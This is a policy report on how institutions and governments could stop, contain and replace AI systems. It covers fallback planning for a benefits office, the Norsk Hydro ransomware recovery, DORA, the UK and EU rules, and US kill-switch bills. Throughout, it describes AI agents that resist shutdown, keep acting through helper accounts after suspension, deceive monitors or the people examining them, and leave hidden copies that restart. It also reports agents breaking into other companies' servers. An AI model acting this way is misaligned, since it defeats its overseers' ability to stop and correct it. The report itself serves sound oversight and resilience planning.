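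Cutting a network or the power could easily do more damage than the AI system. Gruetzemacher expects that a digital outage lasting days could cause severe supply-chain shocks, and that losing power could threaten life-support equipment. These predictions are untested, because nobody has tried such a shutdown to contain an AI system. But the outages at AWS and Facebook showed on a smaller scale how losing a shared service disrupts unrelated work and disables the tools needed for repair.

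A wide shutdown might not stop a system permanently. Dormant copies could restart when the network returns, so lifting the shutdown too early could mean that the harm it did was for nothing. If cutting the network had only an even chance of stopping the system, the cut would be justified only if the system was expected to do more than twice as much harm as the cut itself, even if officials were certain that harm was coming. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing food, medical and power supplies for such an emergency, partly so that leaders would be willing to order a shutdown if one were needed.

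## Working without the system, and the rules that require it

An institution with a good fallback loses less by stopping an AI system, so it can stop earlier and on weaker evidence. It has to decide in advance which work comes first, how much of it staff must complete, who takes charge, and what they must establish before the system returns.

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to decide 1,000 claims a day. Without the system, its staff can decide 250. On a normal day, 200 of the 1,000 claims are urgent because the claimant has no money for food or is about to lose their home.

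### Planning the fallback

Before the office can rank its work, it needs to know where it uses AI. A security executive interviewed by ITPro recommends an inventory of the AI models in important processes, along with the providers, data and other systems that each process relies on. Otherwise the office might plan how to process claims without the model but overlook that the same model also sorts the incoming post.

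The office should rank its work by the harm a delay would cause. Urgent claims come first, and a sensible minimum service level would be to decide each of them on the day it arrives. Staff can do this with 50 decisions to spare each day. The other 750 claims wait each day, so the backlog reaches 3,750 after five days.

This service level cannot last indefinitely. Suppose one in ten of the waiting claims becomes urgent after a week, as people's savings run out. From the eighth day, about 75 older claims a day join the 200 new urgent ones. Staff then face 275 urgent claims a day and can decide only 250, even though applications have not increased. The office should write down how long its minimum service level can last and arrange for extra help to arrive before then.

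Suppose that a large employer closes just before the outage. Urgent claims rise to 300 a day, while the total stays at 1,000. Staff stop processing routine claims but still fall 50 urgent claims short each day. After five days, 250 urgent claimants are waiting, and a new urgent claimant waits a full day. After 20 days the wait is four days, even if no older claims have become urgent. The total backlog still grows by 750 a day, as it would have without the closure, so a manager who watched only the total would not notice that urgent claimants were waiting longer.

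Overtime of 20% would close the gap for a few days. The office could also replace some full decisions with a brief check and a temporary payment. If that takes half as long, staff can handle all 300 urgent claims by using it for 100 of them. They would make more mistakes and would have to review these payments later. A clerk can't waive a legal check on their own authority, so somebody senior has to approve the short procedure before the emergency.

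The plan should also name the person who can start the fallback, and a deputy. Starting the fallback has to take the authority to decide claims away from the AI system and give it to staff. Otherwise, a system that was still partly working could reject a claim that a clerk had just approved.

During a five-day outage, staff would make 1,250 decisions that would be missing from the system's records. They would have to enter these before it restarts, or it might decide the same claims again and pay some people twice. They would also need to check what the system did in the hours before it stopped, particularly if it was already faulty.

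The backlog can outlast the outage by weeks. The restored system decides 1,000 claims a day, which is only enough to keep up with new ones. If staff keep deciding 250 a day alongside it, they will clear the 3,750 old claims in 15 days. The backlog will never shrink if the manager sends them back to other duties as soon as the system returns.

### Staff, simpler software or a second provider

The office could also fall back on other software. These figures are illustrative:

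| Fallback | Time to start | Claims a day | What could disable it together with the main system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | An hour | 250 | Loss of the claim records |
| A simple program that follows fixed rules | A few hours | 600, all routine | A fault in the shared database, network or login service |
| A second AI provider, already connected and tested | Minutes | 1,000 | A shared cloud host or underlying model, or a government order covering both providers |
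| A second AI provider, with only a contract signed | Weeks | None at first | The same causes |

A second provider that is already connected is the fastest fallback and has the most capacity, but it is also the most likely to fail for the same reason as the main system. In June 2026, for example, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its newest model while Anthropic's were suspended. If the office stopped using its main system because it no longer trusted the decisions, another model might make many of the same mistakes. Staff are slower but share fewer weaknesses with the system they replace.

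The office would do well to combine them. If staff take the urgent claims and the simple program takes 600 routine ones, the backlog grows by 150 a day instead of 750. The program cannot handle unusual circumstances, but its mistakes are predictable and staff can trace them. Somebody has to keep its rules up to date, though, which is easy to neglect while the AI system works well.

A reserve is more dependable if it already does some of the work. Form3, a payments company, runs its services on several cloud providers at once (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Each provider carries live work, so Form3 should notice quickly if one stops working. Using several providers would not protect Form3 from an error in its own software if every cloud ran that software. The UK flight-plan system lost its backup this way. Running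 on several providers is also expensive. The security executive who recommended an inventory in ITPro expects a shutdown to put smaller companies at greater risk because they have less money to spread across several models.

### Norsk Hydro's return to manual production

A cyberattack on Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, provides unusually detailed figures on how well a large company can work without its digital systems. On 19 March 2019, criminals spread ransomware, software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them, across the company, which had about 170 plants. As far as anyone has reported, they did not use AI. Hydro's systems were mostly unavailable rather than acting against instructions, but the attackers still had access to the network, so the company had to contain them before it could recover.

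*Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019) reports that IT staff had shut down the network and servers before executives met on the morning of the attack. Managers then wrote warnings by hand, photographed them and texted the photos to plants worldwide, telling employees not to connect anything to the network. Microsoft, which helped with the recovery, published the article on its website.

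The attack did most damage to Extruded Solutions, the division that pushes hot aluminium through shaped tools to make parts. Two days later, the division was running at about half its normal capacity (Hydro, *Update on cyber attacks March 21*). By 26 March, three of its units were at 70–80% of normal output, but a fourth, Building Systems, was almost at a standstill (Hydro, *Update on cyber attack March 26*). By 28 March, the three units had reached 80–85% and Building Systems 40–50% (Hydro, *Update on cyber-attack March 28*). By 5 April, most operations were back to normal or nearly so, but invoicing, billing and reporting were still delayed (Claims Journal, 2019). The company's other divisions had produced close to normal throughout, with more manual work.

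Hydro published these figures itself and had shareholders to reassure, but it disclosed the standstill. It estimated the first week's cost at 300 to 350 million kroner and the total at about 800 million. The first week accounted for about 40% of the total, so an institution that budgets only for the days when production is down will budget too little.

Most of Hydro's factories could keep running at first because their machines were not directly connected to the company's main IT platform, but workers did not know what to make. Extruded Solutions had more than 50,000 shaped tools, and employees relied on software to identify which one to use for each order. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes staff at one plant calling customers to ask for their orders again, then using old computers from storage to print them. A benefits office could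 have the same problem, with staff who know how to decide claims but have no list of claimants.

The ransomware attack on Hydro caused almost no disruption at its plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium. The plant's sales manager distrusted the IT system, so he had a habit of printing all the orders every Monday and keeping them in a ring binder. Hydro's hydropower stations also escaped, but because of a legal requirement. According to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, Norway's emergency rules require hydropower systems to be separate from a company's main IT platform. This separation protected the stations, though one attack can't prove that such rules always work.

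Some machines had been automatic for so long that no current employee had run them by hand, so retired employees came back to help. Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communications, stopped short of saying that the retirees saved the company, but he concluded that Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons". The company thought it made sense to restore some manual controls. An institution shouldn't count on its retirees, because they may be unavailable and procedures may have changed since they left.

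### What a drill should test

Hydro had practised for a cyberattack and could mobilise quickly, but Molland said it had not imagined one on this scale. Facebook, too, had rehearsed a smaller failure than the one it suffered in 2021. Drills should therefore sometimes remove everything that a common-mode failure would disable, including email, printers and the staff directory.

Organisations rarely publish how much work they managed in a drill, so it is hard to know whether a figure like the benefits office's 250 is realistic. The office can find out by switching off its AI system for a full day and counting decisions and mistakes. An hour would be too short, because staff slow down as they tire and easy claims may come first. A quiet day would also make the fallback look better than it is. If the office cannot risk real claims, staff can decide copies of old ones and compare the results with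 the original decisions.

A drill that begins with the system switched off tests only how staff work without it. To rehearse for a system that resists instruction, an organiser could secretly leave one helper account active with permission to change practice claims. Staff would pass if they found and closed the account before they started deciding claims by hand.

### Proof before the system returns

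The attackers had first got into Hydro's network three months earlier, in December 2018, through an infected attachment in an ordinary email conversation with a trusted customer. Hydro's antivirus software found the malicious program a few days later, but by then the attackers had established themselves elsewhere in it.

After the attack in March, Hydro reviewed and cleaned every computer and server, and rebuilt the encrypted ones from backups. Its head of information systems said Hydro had to clean the infected parts of the network before it reopened the healthy ones. Paying the ransom might have unlocked the files, but the attackers would still have been in the network. Torstein Gimnes Are, Hydro's head of information security, told Briggs that the company had to rebuild its infrastructure to be sure they were gone.

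After an ordinary crash, proving that a repair worked can be fairly simple. Engineers find the input that caused the crash, repair the software, and show that the same input no longer stops it. The UK flight-plan engineers reconnected their system before they had removed the faulty plan, and it shut down again. The benefits office could test a repair by having the system draft decisions for 1,000 claims without issuing them. Staff are already deciding 250 claims a day, so they could compare all the drafts with their own decisions in four days.

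If the system made no mistakes in 1,000 independent trials, the office could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 0.3%. (If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of no mistakes would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%.) That still allows up to three mistakes a day when the system returns to full service, which may be acceptable for claims that people can appeal.

These trials provide no evidence about whether the system will obey an order to stop, because nobody ordered it to. If it had resisted an instruction, staff would have to test separately whether it stops when ordered. By the same calculation, thirty successful stops in a row would leave a failure rate of nearly 10% plausible. Staff would need about 300 to lower that figure to 1%, which would take a month at ten a day. Even then, the result would be reliable only if the system behaved in tests as it does in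 service.

The office therefore has to rely more on controls that the system cannot alter, and ask for more evidence after resistance than after a crash:

| What happened | Evidence needed before the system returns |
|---|---|
| The system crashed | Engineers have repaired the cause and repeated the conditions without a crash; the claim records are complete |
| The system gave wrong outputs | Engineers have corrected the cause; staff have reviewed the decisions it affected; new drafts match good decisions by staff |
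| The system resisted an order | Staff know why the order failed; they have closed every old account, helper agent and queued job; orders sent through independent controls take effect |

If the cause was a badly wired button, engineers can repair and test it within hours. A capable system that deliberately undermined control would be much harder to clear for use. Gruetzemacher points out that it might still be running while contained, and could try to deceive or persuade the people examining it. In one hypothetical example, the system leaves behind a program that watches the news for signs that authorities are lifting restrictions, then restarts hidden copies.

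Nobody has reported a case like that, but Hydro faced a similar problem with human attackers. It withheld some details from the public because the attackers still had access and were probably following the coverage. The benefits office likewise should not discuss its containment plan in an email account or shared calendar that the suspended agent can read.

Gruetzemacher considers replacing the affected equipment nearly guaranteed to work, though institutions are unlikely to do this except after an enormous disaster. An office that rents its model has the cheaper option of creating new accounts with new passwords instead of reviving the old ones. Returning to an earlier version of the model is less certain to help. Hydro could aim to restore its systems to their pre-infection condition, but a model's tendency to resist orders might be present in every version the office has used.

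Even after the office has its proof, it should restore the system in stages. The system could decide 100 routine claims a day, then 500, then all the routine claims, and finally the urgent ones. Staff should check each stage before starting the next. After a crash, this might take a few days. If the system resisted instructions, staff should also suspend it without warning at every stage, and keep the manual service ready until the system is fully restored.

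### DORA's exit plans

Some institutions are legally required to prepare. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers digital services from outside suppliers, which would normally include a rented AI model, although the act is not specific to AI.

The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, makes firms fully responsible for their obligations even when they rely on a supplier. Before signing a contract for an important function, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already depends on that supplier or a closely connected one. The firm must also be able to leave the contract without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of service to clients. To do this, it needs a documented and "sufficiently tested" exit plan, and a way to move the service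 and its data to another provider or in-house.

The word "sufficiently" is vague, and DORA does not specify how many hours a firm must work without its supplier or how much of its normal business it must handle. A firm could plausibly test its plan in a meeting, where nobody would discover that the claim records are unreadable without the supplier's software. Supervisors could make the duty much more useful by asking how many transactions staff processed in the last test.

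DORA also requires selected firms to undergo penetration tests, in which specialists attack their systems as real intruders might. These tests may reveal how somebody could break in, but a bank can pass one without showing that it could keep operating if its AI provider withdrew.

Contracts for important functions must include a transition period during which the supplier continues the service while the firm moves elsewhere. This helps if a provider fails gradually or ends the contract. It would have helped little in June 2026, when the US order against Anthropic's newest models took effect immediately. An exit plan therefore also has to work without the supplier's cooperation.

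European supervisors also oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, published on 18 November 2025, drew on the registers of contracts that financial firms must keep, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* reported 19 such suppliers in July 2026.

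A supervisor can inspect these companies and recommend changes, for example to remove a single point of failure. If a company refuses to provide information or submit to an inspection, the supervisor can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. It can't impose this fine on a company merely for rejecting a recommendation.

### The UK's critical third parties

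The UK's equivalent regime also began with finance. Its rules for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once, came into force on 1 January 2025 but had no practical effect until the Treasury designated the first suppliers. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), oversight of the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle began on 13 July 2026. Wraight reported that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November.

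These nine suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers during a major incident. They must also submit a self-assessment every year, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. Regulators oversee only the services the financial system relies on, and each bank remains responsible for its own contingency plans, even if it uses a designated supplier such as Amazon.

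None of the nine primarily develops AI models, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models through their clouds. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that, after the July designations, the committee welcomed the first four and said the government might need to add specific AI firms as financial companies use AI more.

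Whether to do so now depends on how many banks would lose the same function if one developer withdrew its model. A model's popularity alone is not a sufficient reason, because banks may be able to replace a popular drafting tool within a day. From 2027, financial firms will have to give regulators more detail about their suppliers, which should make the question easier to answer.

### The EU AI Act

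Neither financial regime covers the benefits office, but the EU AI Act would apply to it if it were in the EU. The Act's main duties cover "high-risk" uses, which include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and performing safety functions in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

The duties were to start applying to these uses in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before these dates are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must eventually make theirs comply.

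The company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can monitor it, override its output and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If that organisation has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

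Developers must also report serious incidents, including "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, which they must report within two days of learning about it. The word "irreversible" could exclude many disruptions. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, crews restored power within hours, so a similar failure caused by AI might not count under this heading, though it would still be a serious incident if someone died or suffered serious harm to their health. Regulators who want early warning need reports of reversible failures too.

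The Act's biggest omission on dependence is that it does not require users to have a working fallback. A benefits office could be legally required to suspend its AI system with no tested way to decide the next day's 1,000 claims. It would then have a strong incentive to avoid finding dangers that would require a suspension. Public bodies need something like DORA's exit plans alongside the duty to suspend.

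### Whether the US should designate AI as critical infrastructure

Part of the debate in the United States is whether to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a label for systems whose loss would seriously harm the country. In a commentary for SC Media, Travis Rosiek of the data-security company Rubrik argues that the government should do so before a catastrophic attack forces it to. He cites a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which found that the AI sector already has the hallmarks of critical infrastructure because it is concentrated in a handful of models and interdependent with existing critical sectors.

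Rosiek thinks designation should bring resources and shared expectations rather than heavy regulation, with more emphasis on restoring systems quickly after an attack. He also recommends rehearsing realistic failures and listing what each AI system has authority to change, which would be useful under any legal regime. His prediction that organisations will routinely have to recover 20 times a day is much less convincing, since he offers no data for it and his employer sells recovery software.

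One objection to designating AI as a critical sector is that it might change little. The US government already counts information technology as a critical sector, so AI companies arguably belong to one. The label mainly organises cooperation between government and industry, and would not by itself require a hospital to keep a fallback. It would also be very broad, covering both a spam filter and a controller in a power station. The UK's method of designating particular companies, and overseeing only their important services, is better targeted.

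Governments usually protect critical infrastructure by keeping it running, so designating an AI system as critical infrastructure could also make it harder for an institution to switch the system off when it needs to. Governments would do better to require whoever performs an essential function, such as dispatching ambulances, to show that they can continue without a particular model.

### Rules for a system that runs but disobeys

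Most of these rules assume that a system stops working or that its supplier stops providing it. They are less helpful if the system keeps acting after somebody has told it to stop:

| Rule | Who must act | What it requires that would help against a disobedient system | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | The right to end contracts, tested exit plans and plans for containing incidents | A specific test that an AI system obeys orders |
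| UK critical third parties | Nine designated suppliers | Management of risks to their critical services | A duty covering a bank's own agent, if the supplier's service is working normally |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for most high-risk uses | Developers and users of high-risk systems | A means of halting the system and a duty to suspend its use | A routine check that a halt reached every helper agent and account |
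| US designation of AI | Nobody yet | Nothing until the government attaches duties to it | Any binding requirement |

The EU AI Act comes closest, because it requires a way to stop the system. But a stop button that worked when the developer sold the system may fail after the customer connects the system to more services. The duty to suspend use also works only if the user is able to suspend it. If an agent evades the suspension, the office has to close the agent's accounts, and needs to have practised doing so.

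During DORA's transition period, the supplier must keep providing the service while the customer moves away, but a bank with an agent that ignores instructions needs it to stop at once. The contract should let the bank cut off the agent's access immediately, and still require the supplier to return the bank's data and support its move to a replacement.

The military logistics office would get almost no help from these rules. It is not a financial firm, and the EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. It would have to write the same protections into its contracts and standing orders, including a regular drill to check that a suspended agent has really stopped.

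## Emergency plans and legal powers to shut AI systems down

A logistics office or a bank can close its own agent's accounts, but it cannot protect other customers of a faulty model. Only the provider can withdraw the model from everyone, and it may be slow to do so or refuse. To intervene, a government would first need a report of the problem. Officials would have to recognise the danger and warn other users, and then someone with legal authority would have to issue an order and check that the provider had obeyed it. If the model was running abroad, other countries would need to know too.

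No country has built this whole chain for AI. Governments would have to combine a few new AI rules with laws written for other purposes:

| Step | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report an incident | To California now and New York from 2027; no federal duty specific to AI | No general duty specific to AI | To the Commission's AI Office, for the most capable models | To regulators, under rules for network incidents |
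| Officials warn others | CISA, for cyber incidents | National Cyber Security Centre, for cyber incidents | A scientific panel can alert the AI Office | Authorities issue colour-coded public warnings |
| Somebody orders a restriction | Commerce Department, through export controls | Ministers, through temporary emergency regulations | The Commission | Regulators can suspend an AI service |

### What developers have to report

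Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter ordinary deadline of 72 hours.

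Under California's narrow definition, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count even when nobody is hurt, but only if the deception significantly raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer could therefore argue that most of the 2026 intrusions did not qualify. The logistics agent could misdirect several hundred shipments after its suspension without triggering a report.

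A 15-day reporting deadline is also far too slow to serve as an alarm. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July. A report due 15 days later could have arrived as late as 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack began. Such reports can still help officials spot a pattern across companies, but people who need to contain a system have to learn of the problem from their own monitoring or from a victim.

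Neither state's law sets up a procedure for officials to order an emergency shutdown, so that decision falls to the federal government.

### Export control as an off switch

In June 2026, the US government used export controls against Anthropic's two newest models. Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national, even inside the United States.

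President Trump said in September that the government already has adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The June order partly supports this view, since it took two models offline within hours. But Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. A provider that could check would cut off only foreigners, and a dangerous model could keep running for every American customer.

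Export control is also a poor fit because it regulates who may use a technology, while an emergency order has to address what the technology is doing. The statute does not require officials to consider whether a hospital has a backup. It also exempts these decisions from the law under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

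On 23 July, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would create a dedicated power to shut AI systems down. The bill would apply to an AI system if its development used more than $100 million of computing at market prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down.

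The bill sets out a chain from report to verification:

1. The company reports a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
2. The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through CISA, consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determines whether a covered incident has occurred.
3. The Secretary may then order action in proportion to the incident's nature and immediacy.
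4. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and operating records, notifies users where it can, and confirms that it has finished.
5. CISA checks this confirmation through an audit, operating data or an inspection, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

A company that broke the bill's requirements could be fined up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it defied an emergency order. For a company at the revenue threshold, 25 days of fines at the higher rate would equal a year's revenue from the system. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that the bill would also make developers legally responsible for harm done by their software, but the text as introduced penalises only breaches of its own rules.

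Four kinds of event would count as a covered incident:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

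The last category is very broad because it sets no minimum level of harm and does not require control to be hard to regain. It could cover the logistics agent's changes after its suspension, but also the supply plan that ran down reserves to save money, which better checking would fix without a shutdown. Companies that took the definition literally would send Homeland Security many reports about trivial faults. Officials could not order a full shutdown over each one, because their response has to be proportionate, but they would still have to find the serious cases.

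The bill may also not cover the incident that drew attention to it. A covered incident has to happen outside red-teaming (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses) or "other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this problem and notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue that the test ended once the agents reached a real company's servers. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment but doesn't define "other structured testing". Congress could resolve this by ending the testing exemption as soon as a system acts outside its test environment.

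The mismatch may be a matter of timing. The printed draft of the bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so Lieu and Moran evidently had most of their text before they knew about the event it seems to address. This weakens the concern, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident".

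### Objections to a federal order

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told Reason that the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve emergencies. His concern gained some support a month later, when Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. An administration that wanted to punish another company could describe a minor fault as a loss-of-control scenario and order its model offline.

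Supporters can point out that the bill requires a specific incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and lets the company go to the appeals court in Washington. These limits are tighter than those in export-control law. The bill might reduce the scope for abuse if it replaced the improvised use of export controls, but as written it would leave that power in place and add a second one.

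Its appeal procedure is also weak. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary then has five days to answer. The order stays in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary doesn't answer, the request is treated as refused. The company can ask the court to review the order within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling and no date on which an order expires. Customers who lose service cannot appeal. Congress could make orders lapse after a few days unless a judge renewed them. Reuters reported that Senate negotiators were considering a role for federal courts in decisions to block unsafe models, in a proposal separate from Lieu's bill.

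A mistaken order would mostly harm people who depend on the model. If a company waited the full 48 hours to appeal and the Secretary took five days to lift the order, the benefits office from the previous section would lose its AI for a week. Staff would decide only 250 of the 1,000 claims that arrive each day, leaving 5,250 waiting by the end of the week. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned ITPro that a kill switch could cause disruption and economic harm "if it's triggered too aggressively or without clear standards".

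The bill partly addresses this. Officials could slow a system or disable one capability before shutting it down, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether companies should move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. But the Secretary could decide not to require a backup. An earlier version would also be useless if it had the same fault, and the bill does not require the benefits office to keep a fallback.

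A shutdown order to a developer does not reach copies of its model that other people have downloaded. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI already runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that officials would have to find all of it before they could switch it off. The bill also exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses, and an order has little effect on a criminal with stolen weights or a foreign company with no business in the United States.

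Lieu replies that models under their developers' control are already causing trouble. In an August interview that Ted Lieu's office (2026) republished, he argued for passing the bill within the year because advanced closed-weight models were carrying out unauthorised hacks. This is a good answer for most institutions that rent a model, because they depend on a large, law-abiding provider, and the June order showed that the provider can cut them off in an evening. The bill would do little about a hostile user with a private copy, so it should not count as a plan for that case.

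Bill Gates objects to an AI kill switch and would rather require continuous monitoring, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). He told NBC that AI systems do not yet take over computers by themselves and become impossible to switch off. Known incidents support only the second half of his claim. Agents broke into other companies' computers in 2026, but nobody has reported one that survived a properly connected off switch. Monitoring and shutdown also serve different purposes. In OpenAI's chatbot incident in September, monitoring detected the problem within minutes, but staff took hours to stop the run.

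Thierer also worries that companies would do whatever the law required and then stop competing on safety. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security accepts that a kill switch would not make AI secure by itself but thinks it would establish a baseline for emergencies, according to ITPro. The bill would require a company to maintain the ability to shut its system down, but it would not require regular drills to prove it. A company could therefore meet the standard on paper and discover during an emergency that one service still accepted the model's old credentials.

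### The Emergency Button and Stop Rogue AI bills

The AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from Republican senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build a switch to shut it down. Kennedy wants the companies to decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, and Rand Paul did so, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Eight days later, Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House.

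Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under Lieu's thresholds, a small medical company would not have to build one, but its product would still fail if it relied on a model that the government had ordered offline. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy refused because he thought another study would delay action.

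Kennedy told reporters in October not to put "any government in charge of the kill switch", according to FOX 13 Seattle. Under both his approach and Lieu's bill, the company would operate the switch and Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers. Only Lieu's bill would let the government order the company to use it. Kennedy's approach protects companies from political orders, but leaves the decision with people who would lose customers and fall behind rivals by shutting a model down. If a model were harming outsiders more than its developer, the developer could rationally wait too long.

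The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work out how organisations can find the agents on their networks, verify who built them, monitor them and revoke their access. Neither WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) nor IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), both from September, describes any new power in the act to order a shutdown. The bill may still be the most useful of these for the logistics office, where the suspension did not reach a helper agent's account. The guidance would take time to write, however, and the office would still have to follow it.

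Other bills would let the government act earlier, while a company is still developing a model. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would allow the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligent systems and any that can subvert shutdown commands, and would pause advanced development until a new agency had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

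A ban on systems that can subvert a shutdown would be difficult to apply because that ability is hard to measure. In Palisade's shutdown experiments, for example, the result depended partly on how clear the instructions were. A regulator would have to decide how many failures, under which instructions, show that a model has the forbidden ability. The FRONTIER Act would leave more room for judgement, but it would carry the same risk of political misuse as Lieu's bill.

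### Congress after the November elections

The Democrats won both chambers in November, and House Democrats then chose Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth most senior post. He wants his bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. On 26 November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. His bill and the others will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress if they do not become law in time.

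The new Democratic majorities make hearings and votes more likely, but not necessarily laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican votes in the Senate to end a filibuster. Trump promised before the elections to become "Mr. Veto", and even with every Democrat in favour, overriding him would require about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to vote against their own president. An override is possible because all three shutdown proposals have Republican sponsors.

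Democrats also disagree with some of their Republican partners about state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. Lieu rejects federal standards that states cannot exceed, and on 19 November Trahan proposed a version that would keep state laws with stronger protections. If passed, the original wording could weaken existing incident reporting before a federal system has proved effective.

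For now, the executive branch keeps its existing tools. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) notes that these include its procurement rules and a June executive order on a voluntary framework with frontier developers. In September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported in December that Trump had encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. None of these measures can replace the legal authority to stop a provider that refuses to act.

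Even with that authority, officials might not know whom to order to stop. In November, outages and attacks disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN within days of one another. Giella reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said after an investigation that this was neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated operation by another state. To issue an order under Lieu's bill, officials would have had to establish that a particular company's AI was involved. Ordering a model offline because several networks failed at once could have added to the disruption without removing its cause.

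### The United Kingdom's emergency powers

UK ministers already hold a much broader power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting communications, transport, money or energy, they can make temporary regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament. They must show that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days.

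Ministers did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so nobody knows how quickly they could draft a workable order against an AI provider. Such an order would also be difficult to enforce abroad. Ministers could tell a British data centre to disconnect a model, or forbid British hospitals to use it, but if the model ran in Virginia, they would need help from the provider or the US government to shut it down.

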